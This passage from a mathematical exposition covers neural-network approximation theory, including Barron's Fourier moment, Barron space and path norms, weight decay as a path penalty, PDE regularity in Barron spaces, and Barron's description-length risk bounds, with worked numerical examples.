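In this example the upper and lower limits meet, so the best value is known, but in general they do not. Barron left finding the best extension as an open question, and Lee and colleagues still described computing $C_{f,B}$ as an open problem in 2017. Any single extension gives an upper limit, but a lower limit has to hold for every extension. Lee and colleagues developed a technique for proving lower limits and used it to show that a radial function has an exponentially large moment even with the best extension. The figure of 300 million for the modified Gaussian above comes from one extension, and a better one might reduce it on a given ball.

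### Functions that are simple for networks but not for the Fourier moment

A small Fourier moment is sufficient but not necessary for a small network to exist, as Lee and colleagues explain. A single logistic neuron is a network of width 1, but its moment $|w|/4$ grows without bound as the neuron becomes steeper. A step neuron has an infinite moment on any ball that its threshold crosses. The majority function, which outputs 1 when more than half of the bits are ones, is also a single step neuron, but Siu and Bruck showed that its coefficient sum $L$ grows faster than any polynomial in $d$.

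ReLU neurons show the same gap at moderate weights. The function $\max(0,u\cdot x)$ with $|u|=1$ has a slope of at most 1, but the slope jumps at $u\cdot x=0$, so no extension with a continuous gradient agrees with it on the ball, and its Fourier moment is infinite. Schavemaker notes that authors use the name "Barron space" for two different sets: the functions with a finite Fourier moment, and the functions that an infinitely wide network can represent with weights of finite average size. The ReLU neuron is outside the first set, but for networks with ReLU activation it is among the simplest members of the second.

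## How the size of the weights enters the approximation theorems

Barron's 1993 theorem limits the outer weights of the network to a total of $2C$, where $C=rC_f$, but sets no limit on the steepness $s$ of its sigmoids $\sigma(s(u\cdot x-t))$. Barron noted that without such a limit, a search for good weights has to cover an unbounded range, and that very steep sigmoids have large gradients, which make computation harder. Bounding the error on new data also required limited weights, so he worked out how large $s$ has to be.

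### Steep sigmoids

Suppose the activation takes values between 0 and 1 and the steepness is at most $s$. Then some network with $m$ neurons satisfies

$$\Big(\int (f-f_m)^2\,d\mu\Big)^{1/2}\le 2C\Big(\frac1{\sqrt m}+\delta_s\Big),\qquad \delta_s=\inf_{0<\varepsilon\le1/2}\Big[2\varepsilon+\sup_{|z|\ge\varepsilon}\big|\sigma(sz)-\mathrm{step}(z)\big|\Big].$$

The term $1/\sqrt m$ is the error from random sampling, and $\delta_s$ is the error from using sigmoids of limited steepness in place of steps. To see where $\delta_s$ comes from, we cut the interval from $-1$ to 1 into pieces of width about $2\varepsilon$ and put a sigmoid wherever the earlier proof had a step. At any given point, the nearest sigmoid may differ a lot from its step, but its height is only the small change in the target over one piece. Every other sigmoid is at least about $\varepsilon$ away, where it nearly equals its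 step. Since the heights of all the sigmoids total at most $2C$, the combined error from these others is also small.

For the logistic curve, the gap between sigmoid and step at distance $\varepsilon$ from the jump is at most $e^{-s\varepsilon}$. Choosing $\varepsilon=(\ln s)/s$ gives $\delta_s\le(1+2\ln s)/s$, so a steepness of $\sqrt m\,\ln m$ preserves the rate. For $m=10{,}000$ neurons, this steepness is about 921, and the curve rises from 0.01 to 0.99 over an interval of length about 0.01, or $1/\sqrt m$. The bound on the squared error is then about 6.7 times as large as with unlimited steepness, and this factor falls toward 4 as $m$ grows.

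### ReLU neurons and the path norm

Steepness has no such meaning for a ReLU neuron. For any $\lambda>0$, $\max(0,\lambda z)=\lambda\max(0,z)$, so multiplying the inner weights and the bias by $\lambda$ and dividing the outer weight by $\lambda$ leaves the function as it was:

$$6\max(0,\,0.5x-1)=3\max(0,\,x-2)=0.03\max(0,\,100x-200).$$

The inner weight is 0.5, 1 or 100, but the product of the outer and inner weights is always 3. This product is the change in slope at the kink, $x=2$. A measure of the size of a ReLU network should therefore depend only on these products, as the path norm $\sum_j|a_j||w_j|$ does.

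Papers measure the size of the weights differently. *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* (E, Ma and Wu, 2021) includes the bias and measures the inner weights by the sum of their absolute values, $\|w\|_1$. Its path norm is $\sum_j|a_j|(\|w_j\|_1+|b_j|)$, once the factor $1/m$ in front of the network is absorbed into the outer weights. Since $\|w\|_1$ lies between $|w|$ and $\sqrt d\,|w|$, the choice of norm can change constants by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$.

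The path norm depends on the weights, not just on the function they compute. The network $100\max(0,x)-100\max(0,x)$ is zero everywhere but has a path norm of 200. The smallest path norm over all networks that compute a given function depends only on that function.

### The Barron norm

E, Ma and Wu do this for networks of unlimited width. Let $\rho$ be a probability distribution over neurons, that is, over triples $(a,w,b)$, and consider functions on the cube $[0,1]^d$ of the form

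$$f(x)=\int a\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)\,\rho(da,dw,db).$$

Many distributions $\rho$ produce the same $f$. The Barron norm is the smallest average weight size among them,

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal B}=\inf_\rho\,\mathbb E_\rho\big[|a|\,(\|w\|_1+|b|)\big],$$

and the Barron space is the set of continuous functions for which it is finite. The name honors Barron, though E and colleagues point out that their norm differs from the Fourier quantity in his papers.

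One could also define the norm with the root mean square of $|a|(\|w\|_1+|b|)$, or with its largest value. For ReLU networks, these definitions all give the same number. For example, suppose $\rho$ gives probability 1/2 to a neuron of size 1 and 1/2 to a neuron of size 7, so the average size is 4. If we instead give the small neuron probability 1/8 and the large one 7/8, and rescale their outer weights so that both have size 4, their contributions to $f$ are unchanged, because $\tfrac18\cdot4=\tfrac12\cdot1$ and $\tfrac78\cdot4=\tfrac12\cdot7$. The largest size now equals the average.

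The Barron space can also be described in terms of kernel methods. If we fix a distribution $\pi$ over the inner weights and let only the outer weights vary, with a finite mean square, we get the function space of one kernel method. E and colleagues proved that the Barron space is the union of these spaces over all $\pi$, so the Barron norm allows a different kernel for each target.

### Direct and inverse theorems

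The direct theorem of E and colleagues concerns approximation by small networks. For every $f$ in the Barron space, every width $m$ and every distribution $\mu$ on the cube, there is a ReLU network $f_m$ with

$$\int(f-f_m)^2\,d\mu\le\frac{3\|f\|_{\mathcal B}^2}{m}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{path norm of }f_m\le2\|f\|_{\mathcal B}.$$

As in Barron's proof, the network is a random sample of $m$ neurons. On the cube, a neuron's output is at most its size $|a|(\|w\|_1+|b|)$, so the sampling calculation from Maurey's lemma bounds the expected squared error by about $\|f\|_{\mathcal B}^2/m$. The expected path norm is about $\|f\|_{\mathcal B}$. Markov's inequality shows that a single sample can be within a constant factor of both limits. A nonnegative random quantity exceeds $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$, so the error exceeds three times its limit in at most 1/3 of samples,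 and the path norm exceeds twice its limit in at most 1/2. The remaining samples, at least 1/6 of the total, have an error of at most three times its limit and a path norm of at most twice its limit.

The constants 3 and 2 come from this short argument. *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks* (Siegel and Xu, 2022) states Maurey's result in a form where the weights of the approximating network total at most the norm of the target. The rescaling above shows why, since every sample has the same path norm if every neuron has the same size.

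For a target with Barron norm 5, some network with 10,000 neurons has a squared error of at most 0.0075 and a path norm of at most 10. The limit of 10 applies at every width, whereas the logistic networks in the previous theorem need steeper neurons as the width grows.

The inverse theorem applies to any sequence of ReLU networks, of any widths, that converges to a continuous function $f$ at every point of the cube. If all the path norms are at most $Q$, then $f$ is in the Barron space and $\|f\|_{\mathcal B}\le Q$. E and colleagues prove this by rescaling each network so that every neuron has inner weights of total size 1 and an outer weight of size at most $Q$. Each network then corresponds to a probability distribution on the same closed and bounded set of neurons, so a subsequence of these distributions converges to a distribution on that set. This limit represents $f$.

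So the path norm has to grow without limit whenever ReLU networks approach a function outside the space. For a step, the obvious approximation is a ramp of slope $s$,

$$s\max(0,x-t)-s\max(0,x-t-1/s),$$

which has a path norm of $2s$ if one ignores the biases. No cleverer network avoids this growth, because the slope of a function in the Barron space never exceeds its norm.

Siegel and Xu define the variation norm geometrically. They start with all ReLU neurons with $|w|=1$ whose kinks cross the domain, together with their negatives, and form the set of all averages of these functions and the limits of such averages. The variation norm of $f$ is the smallest $c$ for which $f/c$ belongs to this set. On a bounded domain, it agrees with the Barron norm up to a factor of order $\sqrt d$, because the variation norm measures $w$ by $|w|$ and the Barron norm measures it by $\|w\|_1$. The definition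 also works for other neurons. In these terms, Barron's main step in 1993 was to show that $f-f(0)$ has a variation norm of at most $2rC_f$ with respect to step neurons.

The two theorems do not fully determine which functions have an approximation error of order $1/m$, since a network can achieve that rate while its path norm grows. In *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks*, DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2023) constructed strictly larger spaces with the same rate. They measure error by the mean square over the domain, so a neuron whose kink lies close to the boundary contributes little for its weight, because it is nonzero only on a thin cap. On the unit disk, for example, the neuron $\max(0,u\cdot x-0.9)$ is more than 50 times smaller in root mean square than $\max(0,u\cdot x)$, so it can carry a much larger weight for the same sampling error. The right weighting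 depends on the shape of the domain, so it differs between a ball and a cube. DeVore and colleagues add that for two or more variables, nobody has a complete description of the functions that ReLU networks approximate at any given rate.

### The Fourier moment and the Barron norm

A finite Fourier moment $C_f$ does not guarantee a finite Barron norm, and the reason is visible in one variable. For $z$ between 0 and 1, a smooth function satisfies

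$$g(z)=g(0)+g'(0)\,z+\int_0^1 g''(t)\max(0,z-t)\,dt,$$

which is a ReLU network of infinite width with outer weights $g''(t)$. For a wave of amplitude $A$ and frequency $\omega$, the second derivative reaches $A\omega^2$. Building the wave from steps took a total height proportional to $A\omega$, so ReLU neurons cost an additional factor of $\omega$.

E and colleagues accordingly bound the Barron norm by a second moment, a result that goes back to work by Klusowski and Barron:

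$$\|f\|_{\mathcal B}\le2\gamma(f)+2\|\nabla f(0)\|_1+2|f(0)|,\qquad \gamma(f)=\inf\int\|\omega\|_1^2\,|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega,$$

where the infimum runs over all extensions of $f$ beyond the cube. For $\cos(x)+0.1\cos(30x)$ the first moment is 4, but the second is $1+0.1\cdot900=91$, and the bound on the Barron norm is about 184.

In high dimensions, the direct theorem's bound can be much larger than Barron's. For the Gaussian $e^{-|x|^2/2}$ on the cube $[0,1]^{100}$, $\|\omega\|_1^2$ averages about 6,400, and the Barron norm is at most about 12,800. The direct theorem gives a squared error of about $4.9\times10^8/m$, while Barron's bound for sigmoids on the same cube is about $6{,}400/m$. Both error figures are upper bounds, and the true Barron norm may be far below 12,800. Still, part of the difference does come from keeping the path norm bounded, since pairs of ReLU neurons can approximate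 sigmoids and attain Barron's bound only if their weights may grow.

Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, proved that a finite moment $\int(1+|\omega|)^\alpha|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega$ guarantees that a function lies in the ReLU Barron space only if $\alpha\ge2$. Along any line, each ReLU neuron changes slope only once, so the total variation of a function's slope is at most a constant times its Barron norm. If a finite moment of order $\alpha$ were enough, the Barron norm would in turn be at most a constant times that moment. For waves of frequency $k$, the moment grows like $k^\alpha$ while the total variation of the slope over a fixed length grows like $k^2$, so $\alpha$ must be at least 2.

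A specific function in the gap is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^\infty\frac{\cos(2^jx)}{2^j\,j^2}\qquad\text{for } -\pi\le x\le\pi.$$

The function $f(x)=\sum_{j\ge1}\cos(2^jx)/(2^jj^2)$ has Fourier moment $\sum_j1/j^2\approx1.64$ and slope $-\sum_j\sin(2^jx)/j^2$. If the slope had finite total variation $V$ over a period, its wave of frequency $k$ would have amplitude at most a constant multiple of $V/k$. But the amplitude at frequency $2^j$ is $1/j^2$, which exceeds any fixed multiple of $1/2^j$ for large $j$. The total variation is therefore infinite, and so is the Barron norm.

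The reverse inclusion fails because the ReLU neuron has an infinite Fourier moment. Both classes lie inside the larger class of mixtures of step neurons with finite total weight.

| Function on a bounded domain | Fourier moment $C_f$ | Total weight as a mixture of steps | Barron norm (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step neuron | Infinite | Finite | Infinite |
| One ReLU neuron | Infinite | Finite | Finite |
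| The cosine series above | 1.64 | Finite | Infinite |
| Gaussian $e^{-\lvert x\rvert^2/2}$ | At most $\sqrt d$ | Finite | Finite |

An earlier paper claimed that every function with a finite Fourier moment is in the ReLU Barron space, citing Barron's 1993 theorem. Caragea and colleagues explain that Barron's argument shows only that these functions are mixtures of step functions.

They also showed that the individual weights of a ReLU network can stay bounded even when the path norm cannot. For any target with a finite Fourier moment, any $m$ and any bounded domain with an interior, some ReLU network with $8m$ neurons has error at most a constant times $\sqrt d\,C/\sqrt m$ at every point of the domain. Its weights and biases have a bound that depends on $C$ and the domain but not on $m$. The construction replaces steps by ramps of width about $1/\sqrt m$. Each ramp has a slope of about $\sqrt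 m$ but contributes only about $1/m$ of the total height, so the product of outer and inner weight is of order $C/\sqrt m$ per neuron. Summing these products over the $8m$ neurons gives a path norm that can reach order $C\sqrt m$. The path norm of the steep logistic networks above grows at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

Caragea and colleagues needed a new proof because they found a gap in one that Barron had given in a separate paper from the same period. That paper treated the largest error instead of the mean squared error. Barron proved the rate for step neurons and then argued that it carries over to every sigmoid, but Caragea and colleagues could not verify the extension to sigmoids. However steep a sigmoid is, it still differs from the step function near the threshold. If the zone where they differ is thin, it adds little to the mean squared error, but it can still make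 the largest error large. Their own proof covers ReLU networks. The gap does not affect Barron's 1993 theorem, which concerns the mean squared error.

### Weight decay as a path norm

Weight decay, the most common way to keep weights small in training, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training error. It looks different from a penalty on products, but for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network the two are equivalent. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means,

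$$\tfrac12\big(a^2+|w|^2\big)\ge|a||w|,$$

with equality exactly when $|a|=|w|$. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes $|a|$ and $|w|$ but not their product or the function, so one can always reach equality. In the example above, $a=6$ and $w=0.5$ give a penalty of 18.1. The version with $a=3$ and $w=1$ gives 5, and $a=w=\sqrt3$ gives 3, which is the path norm.

Minimizing the training error plus $\tfrac\lambda2\sum_j(a_j^2+|w_j|^2)$ is therefore equivalent to minimizing the training error plus $\lambda\sum_j|a_j||w_j|$. The argument assumes that the penalty excludes the biases and that training finds the exact minimum. It also fails for sigmoids, which do not allow this rescaling.

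In one variable, each ReLU neuron bends the graph at one point and changes the slope there by $|a_j||w_j|$. If no two neurons bend the graph at the same point, the path norm is therefore the total amount of bending, $\int|f''|$, where a kink counts by the size of its jump in slope. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) describes weight decay as a preference for functions whose second derivative is zero at most points. For $\cos(x)+0.1\cos(30x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the total is about 57, and ReLU networks that converge to this function cannot have path norms bounded by a smaller number.

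Savarese and colleagues worked out the one-variable case, Ongie and colleagues extended it to many variables, and Parhi and Nowak developed the corresponding theory of function spaces. In many variables a neuron bends along a whole hyperplane $u\cdot x=t$, so the natural tool is the Radon transform, which replaces a function by its integrals over all hyperplanes, indexed by the direction $u$ and the offset $t$. Siegel and Xu report the result of Ongie and colleagues, roughly, as

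$$\gamma_d\int\big|\mathcal R\,\Delta^{(d+1)/2}f\big|\,du\,dt\;+\;\text{(a term for the average slope far from the origin)},$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the Radon transform, $\Delta$ is the sum of second derivatives and $\gamma_d$ is a constant. This expression equals the smallest weight-decay cost, with the factor 1/2, of networks that approximate $f$ as closely as desired on every bounded region. When $d=1$, the hyperplanes are points, the exponent is 1, and the integral reduces to $\int|f''|$. For a single ReLU neuron in any dimension, the quantity inside the integral is a spike at the neuron's own direction and offset, as *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) explains. A network of $m$ neurons gives $m$ spikes, and the integral adds up their sizes.

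A single ReLU neuron has a finite norm in any dimension, even though its slope jumps, so a finite norm does not always require as many derivatives as the exponent $(d+1)/2$ suggests (order 100 when $d=99$). Only functions that bend in many directions at once need that many.

Linear functions do not bend, so their Radon norm is zero, but their path norm is not. The path norm, variation norm and Radon norm are therefore equivalent on bounded domains only up to the addition of a linear function and a constant, as *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) states explicitly. Parhi and Nowak's main theorem shows that if one minimizes the error on $n$ examples plus a multiple of the Radon norm over all functions in the infinite-width space, some ReLU network of finite width, plus a linear function, attains the minimum. For a wide enough network, weight decay therefore solves a smoothing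 problem over the whole function space.

### Other activations

For activations that cannot be rescaled, such as the logistic function or $\tanh$, the definition of a norm has to specify how much a steep neuron adds to it. The variation norm over all such neurons counts only the outer weight, so a steep neuron adds no more than a flat one with the same outer weight. E and colleagues objected that this gives simple and complicated features the same norm, and proposed $\mathbb E_\rho[|a|(\|w\|_1+|b|+1)]$ instead.

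Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, leave open the choice of a nondecreasing function $\varphi$ that grows at least as fast as the activation. Each neuron contributes its outer weight times $\varphi(\|w\|_1+|b|)$ to the norm. For $\tanh$, one can take $\varphi(z)=(1+z)^k$ with any $k\ge0$. A $\tanh$ neuron with an outer weight of 1, an inner weight of 921 and no bias then contributes 1 for $k=0$, 922 for $k=1$ and about 850,000 for $k=2$. By their embedding theorem, every function in the resulting space has $k$ bounded derivatives, whose size the norm controls. The same activation can therefore produce function spaces of different smoothness, and in their numerical examples, changing $\varphi$ also changed the smoothness of the fitted networks.

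### Differential equations with solutions in these spaces

All of these theorems assume that the target has a moderate norm. One can sometimes prove this for solutions of partial differential equations in many variables. Most of this work uses Fourier norms of the form $\int(1+|\omega|^2)^{q/2}|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega$, where $q$ is the order.

The equation $u-\Delta u=f$ on the whole space is the simplest case. Taking Fourier transforms gives $\tilde u=\tilde f/(1+|\omega|^2)$, so the solution has a finite norm of order $q+2$ whenever $f$ has one of order $q$. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regularity of Second-Order Elliptic PDEs in Spectral Barron Spaces*, extended this gain of two orders to general second-order elliptic equations, whose coefficients vary from point to point. Varying coefficients mix frequencies, so one can no longer solve for each frequency separately. The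 paper splits the coefficients of the second derivatives into a constant part and a small remainder, then handles the constant part as above and the remainder by a fixed-point argument. Even when $q=0$, the solution has a finite second Fourier moment, so it lies in the ReLU Barron space on every bounded domain.

The condition on the remainder is strict because Chen and colleagues put a fixed limit on the sum of the norms of all $d^2$ entries of the coefficient matrix, and with 100 variables there are 10,000 entries. Under a somewhat stronger condition, the constant in their estimate does not depend on $d$. In their example, the limit is 1/2 and the source is the standard Gaussian density. Then $36/\varepsilon^2$ cosine neurons approximate the solution and its first two derivatives to accuracy $\varepsilon$ on a region of volume 1. In 100 variables, however, that density never exceeds about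 $10^{-40}$, and the zero function is already accurate to $10^{-39}$. The result is more informative for the source $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, which has maximum value 1 and a norm of exactly 1 at order 0, so the same $36/\varepsilon^2$ neurons are enough.

Boundaries make the problem harder. In *Barron Space Representations for Elliptic PDEs with Homogeneous Boundary Conditions*, Chen and Huang (2025) approximate solutions of elliptic equations on the unit cube by gradient descent on functions. Each step shrinks the error by a fixed factor but may multiply the Fourier-type norm by an amount of order $d^2$. Every iterate stays in the Barron space, but the norms may grow without limit, so the proof does not show that the solution itself belongs to the space. The number of neurons is polynomial in $d$ for a fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$. In their worked example it is at most $2d^{11|\log\varepsilon|}$,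 which is about $10^{51}$ for $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ with natural logarithms. Chen and Huang list other equations whose solutions are known to belong to such spaces, including versions of the Poisson, Schrödinger and Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations.

Choulli, Lu and Takase (2026) proved in *Heat equations in spectral Barron spaces* that solutions to the heat equation exist, are unique and are stable. Heat flow multiplies the wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-t|\omega|^2}$, so it never increases a Fourier norm. If the initial temperature is $\cos(x)+0.1\cos(30x)$, then by time 0.01 the ripple $0.1\cos(30x)$ has shrunk by a factor of about 8,100, and the Fourier moment has dropped from 4 to 0.99. Running the equation backward multiplies the ripple by the same factor, so an error of 0.0001 in its measured height becomes an error of 0.8 in the reconstructed initial temperature. Choulli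 and colleagues proved that the backward problem is still stable given a known bound on the norm of the solution. The stability is only logarithmic, so each further digit of accuracy in the answer requires an exponentially more accurate measurement.

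## Risk bounds that count neurons

The theorems so far compare a known function with the best network of a given size. In 1994, Barron considered networks whose weights have to come from $n$ examples. If the target $f$ has a finite Fourier moment $C_f$, a suitably fitted network $\hat f$ with $m$ neurons satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat f-f\|^2\le O\Big(\frac{C_f^2}{m}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{md}{n}\log n\Big).$$

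Here $f(x)$ is the average response $y$ at input $x$, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the mean square over new inputs, so the left side is the expected excess risk under squared loss. The first term is the approximation error from 1993. The second is the estimation error, which is roughly the number of weights divided by the number of examples. The two terms are equal when

$$m= C_f\sqrt{\frac{n}{d\log n}},\qquad\text{which gives a bound of order}\qquad C_f\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}.$$

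With $C_f=1$, $d=10$, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and every constant set to 1, the best width is about 85.

| Neurons $m$ | Approximation term | Estimation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0014 | 0.101 |
| 85 | 0.0118 | 0.0117 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.138 | 0.139 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

Making the bound ten times smaller takes about 136 million examples.

In this paper, Barron measures frequency by the $\ell_1$ norm instead. The inputs lie in the cube $[-1,1]^d$, and $C_f$ is the 1993 quantity $C_{f,B}$ for that cube, $\int\|\omega\|_1|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega$. For the Gaussian $e^{-|x|^2/2}$ in 100 variables, $C_f$ is about 80. A million examples then give a bound of about 6, although the function's values lie between 0 and 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 takes nearly six billion examples.

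### Rounding the weights to a grid

The proof replaces the infinite family of networks with a finite list. To do this, Barron first limits the weights. He uses sigmoids that run from $-1$ to 1, for which the approximation theorem holds with outer weights whose absolute values sum to at most $C$, where $C\ge C_f$. He also limits the size $\|w_j\|_1$ of the inner weights and the size of the biases to $\tau$. This limit has to grow with $m$ so that the sigmoids stay close enough to steps. For the ramp, which equals $z$ between $-1$ and 1 and is constant outside that interval, $\tau=2\sqrt m$ is enough, and the approximation bound rises from $C^2/m$ to $4C^2/m$.

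Next he rounds every weight to a grid with spacing $\varepsilon/d$ for the inner weights, $\varepsilon$ for the biases, $C\varepsilon/m$ for the outer weights and $C\varepsilon$ for the added constant. Rounding moves $w_j\cdot x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, since every coordinate of $x$ is at most 1 in absolute value, and moves the bias by at most $\varepsilon$. If the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1, each neuron's output changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the weighted sum of these changes is at most $2C\varepsilon$. Rounding the outer weights and the constant adds at most $C\varepsilon$ each. The rounded network is therefore within $4C\varepsilon$ of the original at every input.

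The number $N$ of networks on the grid satisfies

$$\log N\le\big(m(d+2)+1\big)\,\log\frac{2e(1+\tau)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The factor in front of the logarithm is the number of parameters, and the logarithm is the length of the description of each one. Their product also bounds the metric entropy of the family, which is the logarithm of the smallest number of functions needed so that every member is within a given distance of at least one of them.

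A network of 85 ramp neurons in ten variables has 1,021 parameters. With $\tau\approx18$ and $\varepsilon=0.002$, each parameter adds about 10.9 to $\log N$, which is therefore about 11,100 nats, so about 16,000 bits (two kilobytes) are enough to specify any network on the list.

Weight size enters only through the logarithm. Raising $\tau$ a thousandfold adds 6.9 to the logarithmic term for each parameter, an increase of about 63 percent, while the path norm of a network could grow by a factor of a thousand. The limit $C$ on the outer weights does not appear in the count, because the grid scales with it, and it matters only because a larger $C$ requires a smaller $\varepsilon$. So growth of the inner weights has little effect in this analysis, as long as $\tau$ is at most a power of $m$.

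### From the length of the list to the estimation error

Suppose the responses lie in a known interval of length 1. Barron clips the network's outputs to that interval. For one fixed network, consider its loss minus the loss of $f$, averaged over the $n$ examples. This average differs from its expected value by roughly $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $V$ is the variance of the difference on one example. Among $N$ networks, the luckiest can gain about

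$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\log N}{n}}\;\le\; cV+\frac{\log N}{2cn}\qquad\text{for any }c>0,$$

by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Hamers and Kohler (2006), in *Nonasymptotic bounds on the L2 error of neural network regression estimates*, prove a precise version of this for any finite list of bounded functions.

For squared loss, a network close to $f$ has nearly the same loss as $f$ on every example, and $V$ is at most four times the network's excess risk. For small $c$, the term $cV$ is therefore at most a fraction of the excess risk and can be moved to the other side of the inequality. The remainder is of order $\log N/n$, which is 0.011 in the case with a million examples. The cruder argument that uses the largest gap in the family would give the square root, 0.105.

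### The index of resolvability

Barron's general theorem allows some networks on the list to cost more than others. Each network $f_\theta$ receives a description length $L(\theta)$, and the lengths must satisfy $\sum_\theta e^{-L(\theta)}\le1$. This is Kraft's inequality from coding theory, and it guarantees that a code with these lengths exists, in units of $1/\ln 2\approx1.44$ bits. Giving every network the length $\log N$ satisfies it exactly. The index of resolvability is

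$$R_n(f)=\min_\theta\Big[\|f-f_\theta\|^2+\frac{\lambda L(\theta)}{n}\Big],$$

the best total of approximation error and description length per example. It comes from earlier work on estimating probability densities. There, as Barron and Cover (1991) write in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"*, relative entropy takes the place of the squared distance.

A network far from $f$ can have the lowest index if $n$ is small, because a more accurate one would need too long a description. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008) describe the minimizer in *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk* as the function that best resolves the target at the given sample size.

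The estimator minimizes the training error plus $\lambda L(\theta)/n$. For $\lambda>5/3$, its expected squared error is at most a constant times the index, where the constant is 7 for $\lambda=2$ and 2.5 for $\lambda=3$. Bounding the index with the approximation theorem and the number of grid points gives the risk bound.

The logarithm of $n$ comes from the precision of the weights. Barron and colleagues explain that the best grid spacing is of order $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt n$, depending on how smoothly the fit varies with the parameters. Each parameter then adds about $\log n$ or $\tfrac12\log n$, respectively, to the description length. A finer grid would lengthen the description with digits that the data cannot determine.

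With the actual constants, the guarantee in the example is about 0.21, compared with 0.024 when all constants are set to 1. For the ramp with $C=1$ and $\lambda=3$, the approximation error on the grid is at most $(2/\sqrt m+4\varepsilon)^2$. With a million examples in ten variables, the resulting bound on the index is lowest near $m=100$, at about 0.083, and multiplying by 2.5 gives 0.21. If the responses lie between 0 and 1, always predicting 1/2 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the proved guarantee is only slightly better than ignoring the data.

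Description length is also a better measure than the number of parameters. The one-parameter rule based on $\sin(wx)$ can label $n$ points in all $2^n$ ways, so for some labelings $w$ takes at least $n$ bits to specify. A recent paper, *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026), compares approximation methods by bits for the same reason. Deep networks can approximate some smooth functions with surprisingly few parameters, but their metric entropy is much higher, which can cancel the advantage.

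### Choosing the number of neurons from the data

The best $m$ depends on $C_f$, which is usually unknown. Barron's solution, complexity regularization, is to let the data choose. For every width $m$ and every whole number $C$, the estimator finds the best network on the corresponding grid. It then picks the one with the lowest

$$\text{training error}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\Big[\log N_{m,C}+2\log(1+C)+2\log(1+m)\Big].$$

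The last two terms are the code lengths for the network's $C$ and $m$. They keep Kraft's inequality valid for the combined list, because $\sum_{k\ge1}(1+k)^{-2}\approx0.64$ is below 1. They are negligible, since the term for $C=10$ is 4.8, compared with 11,100 for the weights of the 85-neuron network. The resulting risk bound has the same order as if $C_f$ were known, so the estimator adapts to the difficulty of the target.

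With ten input variables, each neuron has 12 parameters. Each parameter adds 10.9 to the penalty, so an additional neuron adds about 130. With $\lambda=3$ and a million examples, the estimator adds a neuron only if it lowers the training error by at least about 0.0004.

One can also read $e^{-L(\theta)}$ as a prior probability. Barron considers a prior density over the weights and divides the weight space into small boxes. The description length is the negative logarithm of the density plus the logarithm of one over the volume of a box. Maximizing the posterior probability keeps only the first term, which is weight decay for a normal prior. The second term grows with the number of parameters, so the criterion can be used to compare networks of different sizes. Independent Cauchy priors, whose density falls off slowly, give the risk bound. Standard normal priors do not meet the theorem's condition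 because their penalty grows with the square of a weight instead of its logarithm, which penalizes steep neurons too heavily. The condition is met if the prior variance of the inner weights and biases grows with $\tau^2$.

The criterion is a form of the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Klusowski, Kontoyiannis and Rush, in *Information Theory, Probability and Statistical Learning*, describe the principle as choosing the model that minimizes the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. If the noise is normal with variance $s^2$, the description length of the data is $n/(2s^2)$ times the training error, plus a constant. Minimizing the total is then the same as using $\lambda=2s^2$. This can be far below the 5/3 that Barron's theorem requires, and Barron left open whether the theorem holds for such a small penalty.

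Vapnik's structural risk minimization is also closely related. It orders families of functions by capacity and minimizes the training error plus a penalty for the family's capacity, whereas Barron's penalty can differ between networks of the same family. *Penalized least squares, model selection, convex hull classes and neural nets* (Cheang and Barron, 2001) later improved the risk bounds for choosing the network size by a penalty. Hamers and Kohler prefer a method closer to practice, fitting networks of several widths on one part of the data and keeping the one with the lowest error on the rest. Similar risk bounds hold for this choice.

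### Comparison with classical rates

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that the best possible squared error for targets with $s$ continuous derivatives and no other structure is of order $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. With $s=2$, halving this error takes about 11 times as many examples in ten variables and 67 million times as many in 100 variables. Halving Barron's bound takes about 4.4 times as many in either case, starting from a million examples.

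A rate with a better exponent can still give a larger error at a given sample size. With constants of 1 and a million examples, the classical rate for $s=2$ and $d=10$ is 0.019, slightly below Barron's 0.024. For $d=100$, the classical rate is 0.59 and Barron's is 0.074, provided that $C_f$ is still 1.

The two exponents are equal when $s=d/2$. A function needs slightly more than $d/2$ derivatives to guarantee a finite Fourier moment, and classical methods already learn such functions with an exponent just above 1/2. The 1994 bound therefore helps most with targets that have few derivatives but a moderate $C_f$, such as ridge functions.

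Hamers and Kohler assume a particular structure for the target instead of a condition on its Fourier transform. If the target is a sum of one-variable functions and the $j$th input takes only $K_j$ values, then $K_1+\dots+K_d-d$ neurons and an added constant can reproduce it. Their risk bound is of order $(K_1+\dots+K_d)\,d\log n/n$. For 20 inputs with two values each, the sum is 40, while there are about a million different input vectors. The proved constants are large, however. For a million examples and responses between $-1$ and 1, the bound is about 8.4, which is vacuous, and it drops to 0.012 at a billion. Hamers and Kohler attribute the large constants to the difficulty of the worst-case analysis and believe that the estimator does better in practice.

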